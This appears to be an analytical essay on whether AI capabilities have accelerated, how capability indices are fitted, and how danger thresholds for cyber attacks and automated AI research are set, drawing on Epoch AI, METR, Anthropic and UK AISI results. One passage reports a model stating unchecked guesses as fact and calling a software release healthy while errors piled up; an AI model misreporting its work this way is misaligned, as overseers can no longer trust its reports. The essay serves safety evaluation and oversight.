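Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for the same change in four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, including a straight line, a line with a break, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning systems, and several curves that keep getting steeper.

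To compare the curves, it fitted them to the early data, measured how well they predicted the later data, added one observation and repeated the process. The main criterion was the error over the following six months. It also defined the frontier in four ways:

- systems that set a record at release
- the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind
- the best score available on each day
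- a version of the daily scores that rises smoothly between records, so that a burst of small releases doesn't look like faster progress

The main conclusions were the same under all four definitions. Progress had sped up on three of the measures but not on WeirdML. On those three, two separate lines described progress best, with a one-off jump for reasoning systems followed by growth two to three times as fast.

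This is good evidence that a single straight line is wrong for those three measures. It is weaker evidence for the pair of lines, because a forecaster in early 2024, before reasoning systems had appeared, couldn't have divided the systems as Epoch AI did. Several of the steepening curves also predicted well on individual measures, so the study doesn't show whether the new pace is constant or still rising.

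That uncertainty has little effect on forecasts a few months ahead but a large effect on forecasts several years ahead. For example, one forecast might assume steady growth of 14 ECI points a year, while another assumes that growth starts at that rate and the rate rises by two points a year each year. After one year the two forecasts differ by one point, which is too little to detect. After three years they differ by nine points, or almost eight months of progress at the steady rate. The hyperbolic curve, one of the eight, even reaches infinity at a finite date.

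Epoch AI also warns that the three measures are weighted heavily toward programming and mathematics. Software can check answers in these fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts. Progress on skills that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

### The records of November 2026

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scored a record 174 ECI points. Epoch AI's September trend line, extended to that date, gives 168, so the system was six points, or about five months, ahead of the trend. The older line from Ho and colleagues, converted to ECI points, gives about 167.

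Epoch AI published a 90% prediction interval with its trend. To compute it, Epoch refitted the line to 500 resampled versions of the data and added the usual scatter of systems around the line. The old trend's interval for 9 November runs from about 164 to 174, so Claude Fable 5.2 is at its upper edge. Bogaart and colleagues note that the model is above the trend but call it just one data point.

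Updates to the index can matter a lot here. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 166 in September, almost exactly on the trend line, to 169 in November, nearly four points above where the line was in early September. The change to the Bayesian method moved scores by only about one point on average for systems stronger than GPT-4, so it probably doesn't explain most of Claude Fable 5.2's lead over the trend, though individual systems may have shifted more. The sensitivity to perfect scores that Tim H reported is a particular concern at the top of the scale, where perfect scores are most common.

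Adding GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 to Epoch AI's list of thirteen systems raises the rate from 14.2 to about 16 points a year. This is a rough check, because it mixes scores from two versions of the index. A proper estimate would refit the trend to the current scores of every system.

A record on the ECI also doesn't show that a system can do a particular job. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six systems on tasks from Epoch AI's work. The two systems in the title lead the ECI, but none of the six met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee.

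### How much of the growth comes from compute?

Release date is only a stand-in for whatever makes systems better. One cause is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a system. Another is better algorithms and data, which get more ability from the same compute. Ho and colleagues separate the two with this formula:

ability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k describes how much ability rises with compute, and b describes the quality of the training method. Estimating k requires systems that differ in compute but not in method. The estimate uses three families from Meta (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), each with four systems of different sizes. Within a family b should be constant, so the slope of ability against ln(compute) gives k. The average slope was 0.168, which means that ten times as much compute adds 0.168 × ln(10), or 0.39 units of ability. This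 is about 9 ECI points.

With k fixed, they calculated b for the other systems and found that it rose by 0.297 units a year at the frontier. We can turn the formula around to see what this means for compute:

compute needed = exp((ability − b) / k)

When b rises by 0.297, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six. A developer who used the same compute every year would still gain about 0.3 units of ability a year, a little over half of the frontier's total growth of 0.55. Compute would have to grow about 4.5-fold a year to supply the rest.

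The sixfold figure is very uncertain, as the results for the separate families show:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly rise in b | Yearly fall in compute needed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold (2 to 10) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold (1 to 10) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold (7 to 50) |

The full range is from 1, which means no improvement in efficiency, to 50. An error in k affects the estimate twice. If k is too low, the formula attributes too little of the past gains to compute, so it overestimates how fast b rises. It then divides that rise by the same low k, and the exponential magnifies the result. Between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, k falls by 40% and the estimated gain in efficiency rises fivefold.

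Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure but found no strong reason to exclude it. One possible explanation is that k isn't constant. Meta trained the different sizes of Llama 3.1 on similar amounts of text, so compute grew roughly in proportion to size. In Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters added 10.1 ECI points, or about 3.2 per doubling of compute, while going from 70 to 405 billion added 3.5, or about 1.4 per doubling. The intervals around these scores are wide enough that chance could explain the difference. But if returns do shrink with size, a family with larger systems will have a lower k. The formula assumes that k is the same at every scale, and Ho and colleagues didn't have enough data to test this.

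The estimate also depends on which systems define the frontier. The sixfold estimate follows the systems with the highest ability. When Ho and colleagues instead followed the systems with the highest b, the compute needed fell about ninefold a year, with estimates ranging from threefold to 40-fold.

Data from more recent systems could narrow the range, but their developers rarely disclose how much compute they used. In a discussion of the ECI's launch, Epoch AI said it had far fewer compute figures for closed systems, especially recent ones. Epoch AI also tests fewer small systems, but estimating k requires comparing small and large systems trained in the same way.

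Even a complete list of a system's training runs would omit some of the compute that contributes to its ability. A distilled system also benefits from the compute used to train the system it learned from, so Ho and colleagues excluded distilled systems from this analysis. Reasoning systems use extra compute while they answer, but the formula has no term for it, so any resulting gain in ability looks like an improvement in the training method.

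### Could the benchmarks have caused the acceleration?

Researchers design benchmarks around the AI systems available at the time. The shift in 2024 towards benchmarks for mathematics, code and multi-step reasoning may therefore have given more weight to the fastest-improving skills, just as their progress sped up.

The other measures that sped up could have the same problem. METR's suite combines very short tasks, about a quarter of the total, with much longer ones, and progress on it speeds up at about the point where systems finish the short tasks. In Epoch AI's mathematics index, the main benchmark from before 2024 has a shallower slope than the newer ones. WeirdML, which is a single benchmark throughout, shows no acceleration. If this explanation is right, the agreement between the three measures is much weaker evidence of acceleration than it seems.

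Steeper benchmarks alone shouldn't create a false acceleration in the ECI, because the two-parameter model estimates a slope for each benchmark. But the fit also pulls unusual slopes towards the typical value. One reanalysis of the ECI's data found that benchmarks from 2024 onwards were about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, and about twice as steep without that pull. If the true ratio is 2 and the fit uses 1.5, gains on the newer benchmarks will look 2/1.5, or 1.33, times as large as they should, and steady progress will seem to speed up by a third. The measured acceleration is about twofold, so this error could explain some but not all of it. A shift towards reasoning skills could explain more. METR's time horizon is more prone to this kind of error, because its formula doesn't give separate slopes to short and long tasks.

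The evidence from WeirdML is inconclusive. Epoch AI points out that the benchmark gives systems only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on. Epoch AI also has only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning systems, so its analysis could have missed a real break in the trend.

Designers can also exaggerate progress by removing every question that today's best system answers correctly. That system then scores zero, even if it could solve a fifth of similar questions. The next system may score 20% without being any better, and the index will jump.

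Estimated rates of progress are generally less robust than rankings, so a stable ranking is not evidence that a growth rate is correct. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used an item response scale to measure how fast the price of AI services falls when ability is held constant. Its main estimate was 0.73 log points a year, which means that prices roughly halved each year. Leaving out benchmarks with signs of contamination barely changed the order of the systems (the two rankings had a correlation of 0.998). But it changed the distances between them, and the yearly rate changed by 0.49 log points, two thirds of the original estimate.

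Refitting the scale with a fixed mix of benchmarks would test the acceleration more directly, but this requires systems from before and after 2024 to have taken the same tests. Evaluators could run older systems that are still available on newer benchmarks, and recent systems on older benchmarks where they don't yet score near the maximum. The result would still depend on which skills those benchmarks measure, so the mix should include benchmarks for skills that developers haven't prioritised.

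## How is a danger threshold placed on the scale?

To place a danger threshold on an ability scale, someone has to choose an observable result that stands for the danger and then convert it into a number. The conversion is simple arithmetic, and most disputes are about which result to choose. OpenAI, for example, rates a system's cyber capability as Critical if the system can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". That description doesn't correspond to any particular ECI score. A company could translate it into a required score on a benchmark, ask experts where the threshold falls, use a known system or a group of people as the reference, or watch for a change in the rate of growth.

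### A required score on a threshold benchmark

If a company decides that a score of q on some benchmark signals danger, the two-parameter formula gives the ability at which a system should reach it:

threshold = difficulty + ln(q / (1 − q)) / slope

For a required score of 80%, the logarithm is ln(4), or 1.39. In an invented example, the benchmark has difficulty 190, and the frontier starts at 174 and gains 14 points a year.

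| Required score | Threshold at slope 0.1 | Years away | Threshold at slope 0.2 | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 176.1 | 0.2 | 183.1 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 190.0 | 1.1 | 190.0 | 1.1 |
| 80% | 203.9 | 2.1 | 196.9 | 1.6 |
| 95% | 219.4 | 3.2 | 204.7 | 2.2 |

The slope moves the 80% date by about six months, but the required score can move the date by years. A high required score makes sense for a system that has to be reliable, such as an automated researcher, but less sense for an attacker who can retry after each failure. An attacker with a 20% chance per attempt has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, though repeated attempts at the same task are usually far from independent.

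One case shows how rough these forecasts are. Anthropic treats a 90% pass rate on a programming test called Novel Compiler as equivalent to 40 hours of skilled human work. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5 (the report published with a new system) gives pass rates of 77.2% for Claude Mythos Preview and 85.3% for Mythos 5. The two systems scored 158.9 and 161.3 on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. A curve through these points has a slope of 0.23, reaches 90% at about 163.2, and predicts 87% for a system at 162.1. Claude Opus 5 later scored 162.1, and Anthropic measured its pass rate at 80.9%.

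### Asking experts

Exam boards face the same problem when they choose a pass mark, and they usually have a panel of experts set it. In the Angoff method, each expert imagines a candidate who only just deserves to pass and estimates that candidate's chance of answering each question correctly. These chances, summed over the questions, give the pass mark, which the fitted curves convert into a point on the ability scale.

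For AI, the borderline candidate would be a system that is only just dangerous. Suppose a test has three tasks with slope 0.1 and difficulties of 170, 180 and 190. One expert thinks such a system would have an 80%, 60% and 40% chance of solving them, for an expected total of 1.8 tasks. On the tasks' curves, that total corresponds to an ability of 184.7, which becomes the threshold. A second expert says 90%, 80% and 60%, or 2.3 tasks, which puts the threshold at 193.6. This difference of half a task moves the threshold by almost eight months if ability rises 14 points a year.

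The bookmark method lists the tasks from easiest to hardest, and each expert marks the last one that the borderline candidate would probably complete. The panel also has to choose what probability counts as "probably". Exam boards often use two thirds, which puts the threshold ln(2)/slope above the difficulty of the marked task. If the marked task is the one at 180, the threshold is 186.9. With 50% it would be 180, and with 80% it would be 193.9, which would be reached a year later than the 50% threshold.

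Teachers on such panels have met hundreds of borderline students, but nobody has much experience with barely dangerous AI systems. Experts may also misjudge which tasks are hard for AI systems. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of its Easy challenges, 15% of the Medium ones and 17% of the Hard ones. The differences may be due to chance, but the labels clearly didn't predict how hard the challenges would be for Sol.

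### A reference system or a human group

A company could also set the threshold at the ability of a system it already considers dangerous. This avoids guessing about an imaginary system, but it works only if later systems with the same ability have a similar mix of skills. The threshold should be defined by the reference system and not by its score, because every refit can change the score. Anthropic's index had a simple version of this problem. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* explains that Anthropic first anchored the index to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and later corrected the mistake.

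People are harder to use as a reference because their pattern of strengths differs so much from that of AI systems. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company needs at each level of capability, has a threshold of this kind for automated AI research. One way to meet it is for Anthropic's systems to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Anthropic doesn't use the scale to judge whether the threshold has been met.

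Anthropic relies mainly on daily experience here. For Mythos 5, it examined 886 uses by its staff and found 41 in which the system stated an unchecked guess as fact. In one case, Mythos 5 called a software release healthy after looking for only one kind of error, while about 77,000 errors of another kind accumulated. Anthropic concluded that the system was not close to replacing its senior researchers.

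The company also once used automated research tasks as "rule-out" tests. A system that failed them almost certainly lacked the dangerous capability, but a pass was only weak evidence that a system had it. Mythos 5 beat the top human threshold on all but one task, so the tests could no longer rule out the capability.

### Anthropic's growth-rate threshold

The other way to meet Anthropic's threshold is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that probably comes from automating research. In its system cards, Anthropic checks whether AI has caused a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. This threshold applies to the slope of the trend, so people don't have to agree on which ability is dangerous, and the scale's arbitrary unit doesn't matter.

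Anthropic (2026) introduced the AECI in April in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the AECI covers about 300 systems and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, with few links to public data and few benchmarks at Mythos Preview's level. Anthropic fitted a line with a break to its frontier systems and divided the slope after the break by the slope before it.

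| Break placed at | AECI points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The highest ratio is the least trustworthy, because only two months separate Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview. An error of three points in Mythos Preview's score would change the slope over those two months by 18 points a year. But the other two ratios are also close to 2, so the AECI gave no good reason to deny that the rate of progress had doubled. Anthropic's conclusion that the threshold was not met depended on what had caused the acceleration.

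It credited the gains to human research, though it didn't publish the details. It had also followed up early reports that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* quotes its finding that the contributions were real but smaller than they had first seemed, and that some consisted of reliably carrying out a method that a person had specified. A system's score reflects the work that went into building it, so Mythos Preview's own help with research could only show up in the scores of later systems.

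*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* compares two conflicting estimates of how much AI help would double the pace of progress. Anthropic thought that its staff would have to become about 40 times as productive. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a fourfold increase in productivity, roughly what staff had reported in an informal poll, would already make progress 1.75 times as fast. If the pace of progress rises as a fixed power of research labour, a fourfold increase would make progress only 1.3 times as fast by Anthropic's estimate, while by Greenblatt's, less than a sixfold increase would double the pace. The poll can't show which estimate is right, and people are poor judges of their own productivity.

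### One jump or a faster trend?

Results for the next systems seemed to support Anthropic's view. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were on the old trend line, but they didn't enter the slope ratio because neither advanced the company's frontier. Mythos 5 did advance it in June and was included. Its AECI was 161.3, with a 95% interval from 157.3 to 165.4, compared with 158.9 for the best version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic argued that if AI had begun to speed up its own development, each new system should be further above the old line. Mythos 5 was above it by about as much as Mythos Preview, and this looked like a single jump followed by growth at the old rate.

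The argument is sound, but two months of data is too little to support it. Mythos 5 would have gained 2.5 points at the old pace of about 15 points a year, and 5 points at twice that pace. It gained 2.4, but the margin of error on its score alone is about four points, which is too large to tell the two paces apart.

The real margin may be wider. Anthropic gets its intervals by refitting the scale 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. These subsets share most of their benchmarks, so the results vary less than they would with fresh sets of benchmarks. For a simple average, the spread across 80% subsets is half the true standard error. Unless Anthropic corrected for this, its intervals should be roughly twice as wide.

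Opus 5 then scored 162.1, nominally the highest score yet, and was the first Opus system above the trend. Anthropic still classed it as non-frontier and left it out of the slope ratio, because its lead over Mythos 5 was well within the margin of error. Anthropic called the picture "not conclusive". The company's internal measures of research speed, which are mostly unpublished, showed no jump when staff began using Opus 5.

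Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that by the August 2026 risk report, Anthropic saw signs of acceleration in automated research and had less confidence in its assessment than before, partly because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

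The August report also described an unreleased system, Model 2, which staff found noticeably better than Mythos 5 for internal work. Yet Model 2's AECI was only 1.5 points higher, or about a month of progress. *Anthropic Risk Report* suggests that the index underrates Model 2 because Anthropic hadn't given it the broad range of skills that a public system needs. If so, an index of general ability could miss the improvement that matters for automated research.

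### METR's assessment

METR had objected to Anthropic's evidence earlier, in its review of the February 2026 risk report. It agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but said the report didn't establish this. The staff survey was small, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no", and the argument left out the possibility that research could speed up a great deal before AI automated all of it.

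From August to October 2026, METR examined the question from inside Anthropic, with access to benchmark scores, compute data and staff. It reported its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives the main figures. Progress on the AECI since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judged overall that Anthropic's systems were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

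The choice of systems has a large effect on the estimate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes systems from other companies. Anthropic had been improving relatively slowly, so part of its acceleration may be catching up. By contrast, Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including unreleased systems raised an earlier estimate from Anthropic's data from about 1.7 to 1.9. Outsiders who see only the public systems can still describe the data as one jump.

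A jump is easy to confuse with a steeper slope over a single year. Anthropic put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the old trend. Added to a year's normal growth of about 15 points, that jump makes the year's progress 1.4 times the usual amount, even if the slope doesn't change. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with both a jump at Mythos Preview and a new slope afterwards. A slope 1.63 times the old one fitted well, so the jump seems to explain some of the acceleration but not all of it. With so few systems, this is only a plausible reading.

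METR also estimated that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. But METR had no decisive evidence about AI's share, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. In informal polls, some of them put the speed-up as high as 12 times, but METR gave these polls little weight.

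These numbers put Anthropic close to the threshold. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has made it 1.8 times as fast. A doubling due to AI would require a total of 2.25, well inside METR's range. The policy's looser wording requires only a dramatic acceleration that is probably related to automation, and a doubling mostly due to AI seems to be enough for that. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, reads it that way and thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious. It agrees that the catastrophic risk from the systems Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the early warning threshold by then.

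Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could describe the redactions in general terms and state its conclusions freely, so readers do know how uncertain it is. The published part of the reasoning relies heavily on the AECI, which covers tasks with checkable answers and may overstate progress if Anthropic has tuned its systems to the benchmarks for those tasks.

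### Can a general index miss a narrow danger?

The main objection to any threshold on a general scale is that a system can become dangerous in one field while its overall ability hardly changes. Anthropic's own data show how much two systems with similar overall scores can differ in one field. The system card for Opus 4.8 reports an AECI of 155.5, only 2.8 points below Mythos Preview on the same benchmarks. But in a cyber test that involves turning known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks, Mythos Preview succeeded in 70.8% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%, both with safeguards off.

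On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, a system 2.8 points below Mythos Preview should have succeeded 58% of the time. Even a gap of eight points, which would be hard to reconcile with the error bars, implies a success rate of 33%. A regulator who set the threshold three points below Mythos Preview would have treated the two systems alike, because both score above it.

Mismatches occur in the other direction too. Opus 5 scored slightly above Mythos 5 on the AECI but produced fewer complete exploits (99 versus 132) on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine. Anthropic says it didn't deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity.

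Results from the UK AI Security Institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a system tries to break into, strengthen the objection. On an earlier range with 32 steps, UK AISI found that Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished, while Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished in three of ten attempts.

In December 2026, the institute published results for a much more difficult, hardened network in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. GPT-6 Astra broke into the network in every completed run without human help, which GPT-5.6 Sol had never done. The result doesn't show that Astra would succeed against a defended company, because the institute had switched off the safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the systems extra access at the start.

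On the ECI, Sol scored 162 and Astra 166 in September, a difference of about three and a half months of progress. Suppose each system made ten runs. Zero successes in ten runs are consistent with a true success rate of up to about 26%. At a slope of 0.2, four more points would raise that rate to 44%, and a system with a 44% success rate would succeed in all ten runs only about one time in 3,500. The range therefore behaved like an item with a much steeper slope, at least 0.5.

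Steep slopes are to be expected for long attacks in which every step has to work. A system with a 90% chance of success on each of 32 steps completes the attack 3% of the time, while one with a 99% chance on each step completes it 72% of the time. Scores on ordinary benchmarks, which average many separate questions, rarely change this abruptly.

### What a scale could have predicted

Forecasters could not have used the ECI to predict when a system would solve the range, because the range's difficulty and slope were unknown while every system failed it. They could have said only that a system would probably solve it eventually, which is true of almost any test.

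A cyber scale would have done somewhat better. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was a clear jump in the ability to write exploits. Irregular's tests also showed Astra well ahead of Sol. Astra's success rate was 63% on Easy challenges and 39% on Hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for Sol. But neither solved any Elite challenges, so even these results wouldn't have made Astra's complete success on the institute's range an obvious prediction.

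Past extrapolations of cyber trends have underestimated progress. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated that cyber time horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months for tasks done with 80% reliability, and the next systems exceeded that projection too.

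Defenders of the general scale can reply that it was never meant to replace direct tests. Cyber skill also isn't wholly separate from general ability. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports the institute's view that cyber skill increasingly emerges as a by-product of better programming and autonomy. A rising index is therefore a reason to expect new dangers, even if it can't identify them, and evaluators can use it to decide when to look more closely.

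That is a reasonable use if the company sets the trigger well below the threshold. A margin of ten ECI points gives about eight and a half months of warning if scores rise 14 points a year, but only a little over four months if the pace doubles. A single release can also use up much of the margin. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, came out six points above the trend. Companies should also apply the trigger to their internal systems, which can be well ahead of their public ones.

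Evaluators should still directly test systems that score below the trigger in any field where a narrow jump in capability could do serious harm. Sol and Astra were only four points apart, so it is safer to test every new frontier system on the cyber range. The scale is more useful for deciding how soon evaluators will need a harder range, which they have to start building before any system solves the current one.
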